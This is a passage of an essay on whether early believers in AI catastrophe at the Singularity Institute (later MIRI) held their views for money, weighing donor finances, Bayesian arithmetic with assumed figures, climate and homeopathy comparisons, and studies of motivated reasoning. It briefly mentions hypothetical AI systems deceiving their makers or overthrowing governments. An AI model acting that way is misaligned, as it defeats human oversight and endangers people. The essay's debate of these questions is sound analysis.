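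His position in 2002, when he probably became convinced of the danger, was different. The institute was already paying him, but its main backer had been funding work to build an AI, and its stated purpose was still to create one. If he had decided that AI was safe, he could have gone on building it with the backer's approval. By 2011 he had much more to lose by changing his mind, because he had spent years publicly explaining why an AI built without enough care would be a disaster, and the institute raised money partly on the strength of those explanations.

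The institute also depended on very few donors. Thiel's $250,000 was between a third and a half of its income in the year before the interview, by the staff's estimate. Without him it would have received between $250,000 and $450,000, and it was spending about $500,000. *SIAI Fundraising* warned that losing any major donor would force it to cut its services. A later commenter defended the high cost of staying in the Bay Area by saying that the institute would never have won Thiel's support from Atlanta and would lose it by leaving. If the institute displeased him, it had no other donor who would give that much.

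This gave the large donors influence if they cared what the staff believed. But Thiel's first gifts may not have rewarded alarm about AI. When he made his matching offer, the institute's official purpose was to create a friendly AI. From 2007 it was to develop safe general AI and encourage research on it, and the institute first added improving humanity's chance of survival in 2010. A technology enthusiast could have supported the institute throughout those years without fearing AI.

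Tallinn is a better example for the critics. The staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good answer to their arguments, had found nobody, and had become a donor. He was convinced before he gave money, so he had not bought an opinion. But from about 2010 the institute had a rich supporter who had been persuaded by its case for danger, and the staff listed him with Thiel as one of their two most impressive endorsers. Anyone there who had privately come to think the danger was small would have known that saying so might lose the institute his support. No letter or memoir from the time shows anyone in that position, though people rarely write such thoughts down.

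Officers' pay is a rough test of whether the money reached the people who made the decisions. It jumped in 2006, just as the large gifts began to arrive, which is what a critic would expect. Part of the jump may be bookkeeping, because the institute also began that year to report Yudkowsky's pay as salary instead of grants. Officers' pay then fell for several years while donations grew.

After 2010, donations and officers' pay moved in opposite directions. Donations fell by 12% in 2011, while officers' pay rose by 46%. From 2011 to 2014, donations rose by 86% and officers' pay fell by 37%. The pay total depends partly on how many officers the institute had, and Vassar left in 2012. Pay for Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known believer, rose from about $80,000 in early 2011 to $103,120 in 2014, while the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, earned $67,000. Yudkowsky did benefit when donations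 grew, but many employers would give a valued member of staff a similar raise over three years.

Much of the new money went into reserves. The institute's net assets grew from $430,000 at the end of 2011 to almost $2.2 million at the end of 2014, enough to cover more than two years of spending at the 2014 rate. In 2009 the loss of one donor could have crippled the institute, but by the end of 2014 it would have had time to replace even its largest donor.

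### Standing, purpose and freedom

Another part of the premise is that the belief brought little standing, which was true outside a small circle. Karnofsky told the institute's staff that the people who ought to know better mostly ignored their arguments, and that he saw few achievements he would call impressive. In 2010 the novelist Greg Egan put a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" into his book *Zendegi*, with a character partly inspired by Yudkowsky, and readers on LessWrong took it as mockery. The staff told Karnofsky that they were trying to publish in academic journals to improve their prestige. But the academics who could grant that prestige mostly thought the danger remote or hadn't considered it, so a wish to impress them would have encouraged milder claims.

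Holding the belief did bring social rewards within the group. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, gave him an admiring audience, and many of the visiting fellows first heard of the institute there. If admiration shaped what people believed, there should be cases of people losing friends or invitations after giving a lower estimate of the risk, and of others raising their estimates as they gained status in the group.

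The best-documented dissenters did fairly well. MIRI published Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky as a book in 2013. Goertzel was the institute's director of research when it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, his own attempt to build general AI. In October 2010 he published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". He gave up the post that year, after the institute had turned away from OpenCog, so a critic could answer that it was becoming less tolerant of sceptics. Both men also had careers of their own, so their experience is poor evidence of what a student felt free to say in a house where the institute provided the meals. There seems to be no good record of that.

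A sense of mission is harder to separate from the belief, because anyone who sincerely thinks the world is in danger will feel that preventing it is important. If someone kept the mission but changed the reason for it, that would be one sign that the feeling came first. Yudkowsky did roughly this. He first wanted to use a superintelligence to save humanity and later wanted to protect humanity from one, and both aims gave him a leading part in the history of the world.

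This is probably the best evidence that a reward other than money influenced an early believer, but that reward can explain only part of what he believed. Someone who wants a grand purpose might be quick to conclude that AI will decide humanity's future, but that desire gives him no reason to prefer the frightening version to the hopeful one. When Yudkowsky moved from the hopeful version to the frightening one, he had to admit that his earlier plan could have killed everyone, and he put off building AI, which he had looked forward to since his teens. If he had been bored with the mission, he would have had a motive to give it up altogether, and he shows little sign of boredom.

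The early believers also had unusual freedom to choose their work. In February 2011 Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books on rationality, the fellows were thinking about why humanity has seen no sign of alien life, and Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to sort out the evidence on subjects such as diet. Yudkowsky had been publishing a Harry Potter novel online for a year. When MIRI later asked its larger donors of 2013 how they had first heard of it, four named the novel. Few employers would have paid for this mix of work, and someone who enjoyed it had a reason to keep believing that humanity's survival required it.

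If this motive was at work, the belief should sometimes have excused people from tasks they disliked, particularly tasks that might have shown they were wrong. The interview contains one such moment. Karnofsky pointed out that the institute had no patents or commercially viable inventions, and the staff replied that publishing generally useful knowledge about AI could be dangerous. He then suggested that if they really had rare insight into AI, they should be able to use it to make something harmless and useful, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would earn them money and prestige and show them whether they were as good as they thought. The staff broadly disagreed, but said they were still discussing the question and might change their minds.

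Their reluctance can be read as giving up profit for the sake of the belief, which is hard to explain if they held it for profit. It can also be read as declining a test of their competence for reasons only a believer would accept. Karnofsky thought they were making a mistake, and as an evaluator of the institute he was right to withhold his support until he saw results. But the test would have measured their ability to build things, and they could have failed it and still been right that a superhuman machine would be dangerous.

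### Hope of later funding

The premise also assumes that the early believers had no good reason to expect the money that came later. People will work for years at low pay if they expect a large reward at the end, as startup founders do. If such an expectation explained the early belief, there should be plans or letters from about 2000 to 2005 in which people predicted that donors would one day pay well for warnings about AI. The believers' estimates of the danger should also have risen as the prospect of funding improved.

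The early documents contain nothing of the kind. The 2001 announcement asked for donations, as any new charity does, so that the founders could build something. They also expected their own AI to reach the human level within about ten years, which gave them little reason to spend those years waiting for a better salary.

Working on AI risk in the hope of later money would have been a poor gamble. Suppose a programmer in 2002 gave up $10,000 a year for ten years to work on it, or $100,000 in all, and thought there was a 5% chance that the subject would one day attract serious money. To break even on average, he would need that outcome to bring him an extra $2 million, because 5% of $2 million is $100,000. Yudkowsky's annual pay did pass half a million dollars in 2023, but someone able to foresee that in 2002 could have made money more easily in other ways.

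By 2011 the hope was more reasonable. The staff told Karnofsky they had no immediate plans for much more money, apart from Vassar's panel of experts and perhaps better living and working quarters. But they also said that once they had the right groundwork and team, a project to build a Friendly AI could cost "several million dollars per year", which was several times their budget. They already knew two very rich men who took them seriously.

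Such a future was still far from certain. Muehlhauser, who arrived at the institute as an intern in April 2011, later wrote that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see it from the inside "and it wasn't pretty". In May 2012 Karnofsky explained publicly why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Joining it then was still a considerable career risk for an ambitious person, but at least some rich people were already interested. The claim that believers had no reason to expect more money is therefore convincing for the founders and much less so for people who joined after about 2010.

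## What it proves that a belief came before its rewards

Suppose the chronology reply is right that the founders of the Singularity Institute believed in AI catastrophe early and neither had nor expected much reward for it. Defenders usually want to conclude that reward did not cause the belief. Many also treat the belief, often without noticing, as a response to good evidence, or simply as true. The dates give real support to the claim that reward did not cause the belief, provided that "reward" means money, but almost none to the claim that the belief was a response to good evidence.

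### A calculation with assumed numbers

A salary that began in 2015 cannot have produced a belief that someone already held in 2002. The hope of a salary could have produced it, so an early date is evidence, though not proof, that pay did not form the belief.

Under Bayes' rule, the strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the odds held before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the new odds. Here the evidence is that a person stated a belief before there was money in it. One hypothesis is that pay formed the belief, and the other is that something else did, such as an argument, a gloomy temperament or a persuasive friend.

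These numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. An undecided listener starts with a 50% probability that pay formed the belief, or odds of 1 to 1. If something else formed it, the belief could have appeared early or late, so we can put the chance of seeing it early at 40%. If pay formed it, an early appearance needs an unusual explanation, such as a private hope of funding or an unrecorded benefactor, so we can put the chance at 5%. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 5, or 8, so the odds are now 8 to 1 against pay having formed the belief, and the probability that it did is one in nine, or about 11%.

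The dates should make both critics and sympathisers less confident that pay formed the belief, but the two can reasonably still disagree widely because they started from different views. A critic who was 90% sure starts at odds of 9 to 1 and ends at 9 to 8, or 53%, and so still thinks it slightly more likely than not. A sympathiser who started at 10% ends at just over 1%.

The result depends just as much on the assumed 5%. That figure may be too high for the institute's founders, who left no sign of expecting such money. At 1%, the likelihood ratio is 40, and the listener who started at 50% ends at about 2%. The 5% is probably too low for someone who joined around 2011, when later funding was easier to foresee. If the hope of money raises it to 20%, the ratio is only 2 and the listener ends at 33%.

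Non-monetary rewards weaken the result further. Admiration within the group, a sense of mission and the freedom to choose one's own work were available almost from the start. If the critic's hypothesis is that a reward of any kind formed the belief, an early date is about as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival. The ratio is then 1, and the listener stays at 50%. (Strictly, the starting figure should be higher in this case, because the hypothesis now covers more ways of being rewarded.)

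| What counts as a reward | Chance of early belief if the reward formed it | Chance of early belief if something else formed it | Likelihood ratio against the reward | Probability that the reward formed it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in hand | 5% | 40% | 8 | 11% |
| Money in hand or hoped for | 20% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| Any reward, including admiration and purpose | 40% | 40% | 1 | 50% |

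A critic who falls back on the bottom row has replaced "they are paid to be doomers" with a much weaker accusation, "they enjoy feeling important". Almost everyone with a strong public opinion gets some admiration or sense of purpose from it, including the people who make the incentive charge.

The same arithmetic makes late belief evidence that pay formed it. On the figures in the top row, a belief formed by pay had a 95% chance of appearing late, and a belief formed by something else had a 60% chance. An undecided listener who learns that a researcher took up the subject in 2021 should therefore raise the probability that pay formed the belief from 50% to about 61%. This small change should probably be smaller still, because progress in AI gave people an honest reason to become worried when they did. But it applies to most of the people now working on AI safety, while the drop to 11% for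 early believers applies to a few dozen.

The calculation also leaves the charge of inflation alone, since it asks only whether pay formed the belief.

### Two old beliefs, one of them wrong

Ruling out pay as the source of a belief shows only that the belief came from something else. That could be careful reasoning, but people also get beliefs from novels, their parents, and a few unrepresentative cases. Yudkowsky, for example, expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 though nobody was paying him to, and no such war happened.

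Comparing two much older beliefs makes the point clearer. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, trying to explain the ice ages, calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, gathered temperature records from many countries and argued that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was already warming the planet. Neither man could have hoped for a job in climate research as it exists today, and both expected the warming to do more good than harm.

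Homeopathy is a century older than Arrhenius's calculation. The German physician Samuel Hahnemann proposed in 1796 that a substance that causes certain symptoms in a healthy person can cure the same symptoms in a sick one. He had taken cinchona bark, a malaria remedy, and reported that it gave him the symptoms of malaria. By then he had largely given up his medical practice and was supporting a growing family partly by translating books. He later diluted his remedies so heavily that many contained no molecules of the original substance. Homeopathy is now a substantial business, and a federal survey estimated that American adults spent $2.9 billion on its remedies in 2007.

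Homeopathy and the greenhouse theory both came long before the money that now surrounds them, but only the greenhouse theory is right. In 2005 Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 trials of homeopathy with 110 trials of conventional medicine in *The Lancet*. Among the larger and better-run trials, they found a clear benefit from conventional medicine but none from homeopathy that they could distinguish from a placebo. If a belief were more likely to be true because its first believers were unpaid, that would support homeopathy at least as well as the greenhouse theory, since people believed in homeopathy without large rewards for longer.

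The match isn't perfect, because both men could hope for some reward. Hahnemann was a doctor and could hope that a new method would bring him patients, as it eventually did, including rich ones in Paris. Arrhenius could hope for scientific credit. But these hopes don't explain why Arrhenius's theory survived testing and Hahnemann's failed.

A defender could fairly object that two examples are little evidence of how often unpaid beliefs are true. It is quite plausible that unpaid beliefs are true more often than paid ones, in which case an early date would be some evidence that a belief is true. Checking this would require a large collection of old unpaid theories, including the failures, which are hard to find. People remember Arrhenius's 1896 calculation because it turned out to matter, but most of the unpaid theories from that year are forgotten.

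### How climate scientists answered the same charge

Climate scientists have faced a similar charge of paid-for belief for decades. Skeptical Science, a website that answers common objections to climate research, traces the hostility toward climate scientists mainly to the 1980s and early 1990s, when serious action on climate change began to look possible and was perceived as a threat to corporate profits. One result was the claim that the scientists were only in it for the grant money. In August 2011 Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, said that a substantial number of scientists had manipulated data to keep "dollars rolling into their projects", according to *Climate scientists and money*.

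Many of the answers concerned pay. Skeptical Science looked up salaries in the geosciences department at Penn State, where the climatologist Michael Mann then worked, and found that tenured professors averaged about $120,000 and new hires a little under $70,000. It also quoted Scott Mandia, who gave a lecture on climate change in 2009, after which a man in the audience called climate change a hoax to enrich scientists. Mandia's wife shouted back that he wasn't making any money from it. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe explained how universities and researchers divide up a grant, and UGA Extension's *How much do climate scientists get paid* recommended her account to readers who had met the accusation. The correction is useful, because a researcher who wins a million-dollar grant does not take home a million dollars. But the grant may still pay the researcher's salary and students, which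 is a reason to want the next one.

Others made the opportunity-cost reply. HuffPost Australia's *Scientists getting filthy rich on climate change* reported that many of Mann's former university colleagues had gone to work on Wall Street. It included an interview with a young ocean scientist in Tasmania who earned $80,000 a year and thought he could earn $200,000 working with data. *Climate scientists and money* instead put total climate research funding in the single-digit billions and described it as tiny beside the commercial revenue at stake. The oil and gas industry alone takes in trillions of dollars a year.

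All of this made the accusation less believable, but it couldn't show that carbon dioxide warms the planet. A homeopath with a modest practice could give the same answers about his income, and they wouldn't show that homeopathy works. Physical evidence gathered over most of a century settled the question of warming.

In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström raised a serious objection to Arrhenius's theory. His laboratory experiment suggested that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. Many scientists accepted this for decades. In the 1950s Gilbert Plass used better measurements and an early computer to show that extra carbon dioxide still traps heat, largely because of what happens in the thin, cold air higher up. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide continuously on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958,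 when the air contained about 315 parts per million. It now contains more than 420. The proportions of carbon isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) have also shifted as expected from burning fossil fuels.

The theory also led to a prediction that its main rival, a brighter sun, did not. A brighter sun should warm the upper atmosphere along with the lower, whereas carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated this pattern in 1967, and later measurements from balloons and satellites showed it, though damage to the ozone layer accounts for part of the cooling.

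Some of the most persuasive testimony about global warming came from people with a financial incentive to deny it. *The Farce That Will Not Die*, a forum post reproducing a fact-check of the accusation, notes that the oil companies' internal research supported the scientific consensus. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the temperature records, reanalysed them with funding partly from a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and almost entirely caused by humans. A belief that survives an incentive to reject it has passed a harder test than one that began before any incentive existed. Even so, Muller's change of mind is convincing mainly because anyone can check the temperature data he used.

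For AI catastrophe there is no record comparable to Keeling's, which may be one reason the argument returns so often to motives.

### The same reply from the other side

People who think the danger is small can make the chronology reply too. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize in April 2025. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs, and it eventually aims to automate all valuable work. That November, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025) argued that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, supports an extreme conclusion with parables and makes no testable predictions about present systems.

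The founders had a lot at stake. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reported in August that Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with their company, Mechanize. Google had completed a deal to hire Mechanize's talent by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report.

In January 2026, commenting on a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nick Laing wrote that he found it hard to read the essay in good faith when its authors' business depended on speeding up AI. Barnett conceded that the suspicion was more plausible in his case than in Yudkowsky's, because he stood to profit far more, but said he had formed his core views before he could profit much from them. He pointed to hundreds of comments, posts and conversations since at least 2023,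 and said that as far as he remembered, he had no plan to start an AI company until very shortly before Mechanize.

In February 2024, Matthew Barnett asked in his thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* why so few effective altruists had explored the case for speeding AI up. In April 2024 he wrote there that giving AI systems human-friendly aims would probably be "somewhat easy". He also doubted that any single AI would become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. So he had published the main parts of his position about a year before the company existed.

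His views did shift in one respect. In 2023 he described a gradual loss of human control to AI as somewhat likely and very bad. He later said he had chosen his words poorly and objected mainly to AI systems taking power by force, and much less to people handing it over peacefully. A critic of Yudkowsky would probably seize on a change like this in his views, and it deserves the same treatment here. He may have been clarifying his view, or his view may have become more comfortable as his plans changed, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

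Barnett added that someone who was after money could have kept quiet about his views, or started a company that called itself safety-minded while doing capabilities research. A commenter, Nick K., replied that this was a defence against a charge of deception, and nobody in the exchange had shown any. He wrote that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and that people will give up a lot to keep a flattering story about themselves. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to a safety researcher who says she would have chosen an easier subject if she had wanted money.

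Yarrow Bouchard, who admired the essay, made a comparison that Barnett's critics had left out. She wrote that the same kind of evidence strongly suggests Yudkowsky formed his views independently of money. She disliked accusations of motivated reasoning because people easily accuse their opponents of it while overlooking it in themselves. If old posts clear Barnett of the charge that his beliefs were paid for, then the 2001 book and the early essays must also clear Yudkowsky, and vice versa.

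The two records need not carry equal weight. Yudkowsky's belief preceded his first really large salary by about twenty years. Barnett's documented doubts preceded his company by only one or two years, when anyone in the field could see that investors were pouring money into AI. On the assumed figures, Yudkowsky belongs in the top row of the table and Barnett probably in the middle one. But Barnett was then working at Epoch, which depended heavily on grants from Open Philanthropy, so his doubts can hardly have been a way to please the people funding his job. He writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that a prominent effective altruist later publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding the startup. These details should affect how much each record changes a listener's mind, but they don't justify counting early dates for only one side.

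Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Barnett considers extinction a credible but small risk, and expects people and AI systems to live together peacefully. These positions cannot both be right, yet someone who took early belief as a sign of truth would have to accept both.

### Removing a reason for distrust

The chronology reply is most defensible as an answer to Andreessen's advice to discount paid worriers, not as evidence that the belief is true. A defender can point out that these people formed the belief before there was money in it, so readers should give their testimony the weight they would have given it if nobody had mentioned money.

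The philosopher John Pollock gave the example of someone who sees an object that looks red, concludes that it is red, and then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so. Pollock called this kind of information an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. If she later learns that the light was off when she looked, her original reason is as good as it was before. The incentive charge is like learning about the red light, and the chronology reply is like learning that it was off. The reply removes one reason to distrust the believers' judgment, but their judgment may still be poor for other reasons.

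Suppose a listener puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 2%, and would raise his estimate to 6% on hearing that a thoughtful person who had studied the subject for years put it at 20%. He accepts the incentive charge, so he ignores that person and stays at 2%. The chronology reply, if he accepts it, raises his estimate to 6% but gives him no reason to go on to 20%.

Restoring trust matters more for some claims than for others. A reader can look for a mistake in Omohundro's argument about machines and resources without knowing who paid him. An estimate such as a 20% chance of catastrophe is harder to inspect, and the listener depends heavily on the speaker's judgement. The incentive charge therefore weakens such estimates most, and defenders most need the chronology reply for them, but few early believers gave figures. An early date is also evidence only for the judgement a person made then,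 and cannot rule out that the belief has since come to depend on pay.

Judging the arguments on their merits is slow work, as the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky illustrates. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on machines too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on a machine strong enough to do it. Barnett and his co-founders answer that there is a long middle range. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down yet could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend time in a similar position while their makers find and correct faults. To decide between them, a reader needs to know how quickly systems will pass through that range, and whether the faults of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones closely enough for the corrections to carry over. The first question is close to what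 Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about in 2008.

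## How a belief that began without pay can come to depend on it

In Pollock's example, the red light may have been off when the woman first looked. If she is still looking years later, somebody may have switched it on since. Many of the people who believed in AI catastrophe in 2002 or 2005 and still work on the subject are now paid for that work. AI has changed enormously since then, so they have repeatedly had to decide whether to keep their original belief.

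### What a belief rests on now

The origin of a belief is whatever first led a person to hold it, and its maintenance is whatever keeps her holding it as strongly as she does now, including anything that stops her from revising it. The two often differ harmlessly. For example, a child believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia because her mother told her so. Thirty years later she has seen it on maps and read news from its parliament. If she then learned that her mother used to make up answers to geography questions, she would have no reason to doubt this one, because her belief no longer depends on what her mother told her.

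Philosophers use the term basing relation for the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. A person can have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* describes a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty. She ignores them, tosses a coin and believes he is guilty because it came up heads. Her belief is true, but she doesn't hold it for the reasons the trial gave her. Turri argues that a person believes something for a reason when the reason causes the belief in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes, such as when a man finds a piece of evidence so startling that he falls over, hits his head and wakes up believing what it supports.

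Something can cause a belief without being one of the believer's reasons for it. In Neta's *Basing as Conjuring* (2015), a woman called So-Hyun believes that a dog is a Chinese Crested, and she noticed the dog only because Adede pointed at it. The pointing helps explain why she has the belief, but her reason for it may be how the dog looks.

Pay usually works more like the pointing. Hardly anyone concludes that AI is dangerous because they are paid to worry about it. A researcher may believe in the danger for Omohundro's reasons, while her salary affects which objections she reads and how hard she looks for a flaw in them. A critic would then be right that money helps to maintain her belief, even though it is not among her reasons. Asking researchers for their reasons therefore can't settle whether pay helps to maintain their beliefs.

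Some philosophers deny that a reason must cause a belief in order to justify it. In 1971 Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because tarot cards told him so. The cards prompt him to go back over the evidence, and he finds a complicated argument for the client's innocence that he can see is sound. But the crime is so horrible that only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thought the lawyer still knows his client is innocent. A safety researcher could likewise say that even if her salary keeps her convinced, she can produce a good argument. That may entitle her to the belief, but it doesn't help a listener who can't judge the argument and is relying on her conviction.

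Asking what she would believe if the pay stopped, or if it came from people who hoped the danger was small, may not reveal the pay's influence, because her arguments and her salary can both support the belief. Her arguments may be enough today, so that losing the salary would change nothing. But if a new discovery undermined them, the salary might keep her believing anyway.

### When the history of a belief is a reason for doubt

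The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by how someone came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said in 1890 that he had thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the ring, but chemists later confirmed it by other means. It would be a genetic fallacy to reject the ring because the idea came from a daydream, or to conclude that AI is safe because donors pay people to say it isn't.

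The history of a belief can still affect how confident a person should be in it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford, as he had, mostly accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it too. In his 2010 paper "You Just Believe That Because...", Roger White argued that learning what caused a belief does not in itself undermine it. The discovery matters when it is evidence that the person formed the belief in an unreliable way, or when it draws attention to disagreement among equally capable people, which would matter whatever had caused the belief.

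Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) considers the casual accusation that someone believes something only because she is a liberal, a Christian or an American. Vavova argues that evidence of such an influence should lower a person's confidence to the extent that it gives her good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the judgement in question, so someone accused of weighing the arguments badly can't clear herself by weighing them again in the same way.

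Suppose a researcher first heard the case for AI risk in a reading group at her university that a donor had paid for. The funding explains how the argument reached her, but it is little evidence about whether she judged it well. If the group read only one side, she has more reason to worry and should read the other side. Now suppose she learns that experts usually shift their estimates toward the answer their employer would like. She then has an independent reason to think her own estimate may be off, even if she can find nothing wrong with her reasoning.

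Many real cases fall between these two. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls them gray cases, in which the history of a belief gives someone a reason to reconsider the question but not to give the belief up. A paid belief in AI catastrophe is probably often a gray case. How thoroughly someone should reconsider depends on how much a stake in the answer tends to bias a person's judgement, which psychologists and economists have tried to measure.

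### How wanting a conclusion affects reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda, then a psychologist at Princeton, drew on several decades of experiments to explain how people come to believe what suits them. She distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and thought that the second works through ordinary thinking.

A person who wants a conclusion to be true begins by asking herself whether it is. People tend to test an idea by looking for cases that fit it, so her question already favours the answer she wants. She then searches her memory selectively. In one experiment, people led to think introversion desirable remembered more times when they had been introverted than people led to think extraversion desirable did. In another, those led to favour introversion remembered such times faster. She uses what she finds to build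 a justification that she thinks would convince a neutral observer. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

People scrutinize new evidence unevenly. Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the health risks as mild, so it is hard to attribute the result to what coffee drinkers already believed about coffee. In a later experiment, readers with a reason to reject a study on caffeine rated its methods as less sound, although they could still tell its stronger points from its weaker ones.

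Another psychologist, Arie Kruglanski, thought that people with different wishes reason in much the same way but stop, or "freeze", at different points. Kunda thought that a wish could also change which facts and rules people use as they reason. Either process could affect a safety researcher. She may check an experiment three times if it suggests that AI systems are safer than she thought, but only once if it suggests that they are more dangerous.

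Kunda also insisted that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". Students who had endorsed a law restricting free speech became less opposed to it than other students, but they still opposed it. Extraverts who had come to think introversion useful rated themselves as somewhat less extraverted, but still as extraverts. The bias can also disappear when people have too little information to justify the belief they want. In one study, men knew only trivia about a woman, such as her taste in food. Those who expected to date her rated her no more likeable than those who expected only a brief meeting.

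Pay is therefore unlikely to persuade a competent researcher of something she can see is absurd. But the literature on AI risk is full of plausible arguments on both sides, and researchers have not agreed on how to turn them into a probability. A researcher who wants the probability of catastrophe to be 20% rather than 5% can find respectable reasons for it, and so can one who wants it to be 1%.

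Trying to be fair does not reliably remove bias. People with strong opinions on capital punishment were harsher on studies that contradicted their views, and telling them to be objective made no difference. The bias went away when the experimenters asked them what they would have thought of the same study if its results had been the opposite.

A stake in the answer can improve a person's reasoning. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people have to judge how likely that is. Most wrongly ignore how common green cars are in the town. In one experiment, people asked to answer as the green-car company's lawyer did use that information. Paid critics of AI risk and paid believers in it may likewise each notice real mistakes that the other side has missed in its own work.

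Kunda also suspected that giving up a long-held belief might be as unpleasant as facing an unwelcome fact. If so, the early believers have a motive unrelated to pay for not changing their minds, and that motive has probably grown over the years.

She admitted that the evidence for her account was mostly indirect and that the case was "by no means ironclad". Many of her examples concern students judging their own personalities. Three later experiments come closer to the kind of judgement that the incentive charge is about.

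### Reading the case before taking a side

In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published an experiment that comes close to directly testing the chronology reply. They varied whether people read the evidence before or after they acquired a stake in it.

The participants were students who worked in pairs on a lawsuit adapted from a real case in Texas. One student in each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver who had hit him. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and other material. Each student privately guessed how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned a small bonus if the guess was close. The pair then tried to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the judge's figure applied and both paid legal costs.

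In 47 pairs, the students learned which side they were on before they read the file. The motorcyclists' guesses were on average $18,555 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. In another 47 pairs, who learned their side only after reading, the average gap was $6,936 and 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same file and the same bonus for accuracy, so the change in order alone reduced the gap by more than 60%.

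Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, which would explain why it mattered when students learned their side. A student who knew her side before reading could interpret each page in its favour, while one who learned it afterwards had already evaluated most of the material. This is good evidence for the chronology reply as a defence of a person's first judgement, because someone who has thought a question through without a stake is partly protected when she later gains one.

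But the students in the second group read the whole file before they took a side, whereas much of the evidence about AI did not exist in 2005. There were no large language models and no published experiments on whether such systems deceive their makers. Someone who began worrying that year weighed the early arguments before being paid, much as the second group did, but may have been drawing a salary when she weighed most of the later evidence. For that evidence, she is closer to the students who learned their side first.

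Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of people with real money at stake, the negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When both sides listed comparable nearby districts, the unions tended to name districts that paid teachers more than the ones the boards named, by about $700 a year on average. Some negotiators may have been bargaining with the researchers instead of saying what they believed, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. But it suggests that experienced people who return to the same question year after year don't necessarily lose the bias.

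Listing the weaknesses of one's own case is a partial remedy. In a follow-up to the lawsuit experiment, students who had to do this before negotiating failed to settle 4% of the time, compared with 35% for students who did not.

### Experts and debaters

Students in mock lawsuits may be easier to sway than professionals. In American courts, psychologists and psychiatrists often judge how dangerous an offender is, and those hired by the prosecution tend to give the same person higher scores than those hired by the defence. Lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way, or experts may lean toward whoever hired them. Similarly, if people with AI safety grants are more worried than people without them, donors may have chosen people who were already worried, which bears on how the belief spread, or the grants may have raised people's estimates of the risk.

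To separate the two explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files for *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They told some experts they were working for the prosecution and others they were working for the defence. But everyone scored the same four files, which came from old court cases, Big Think reported.

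The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The researchers measured the difference as d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of scores within a group. The largest d was 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution-side expert gave a higher score in that case than about 80% of defence-side experts.

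The experts used two scoring systems, and the effect was generally larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, which leaves more to judgement. Assessors using it rate traits such as lack of remorse, while the Static-99R is scored mostly from facts such as the offender's age and past convictions. Estimating the chance of AI catastrophe depends on judgement even more than scoring the checklist, which at least has a manual and training courses.

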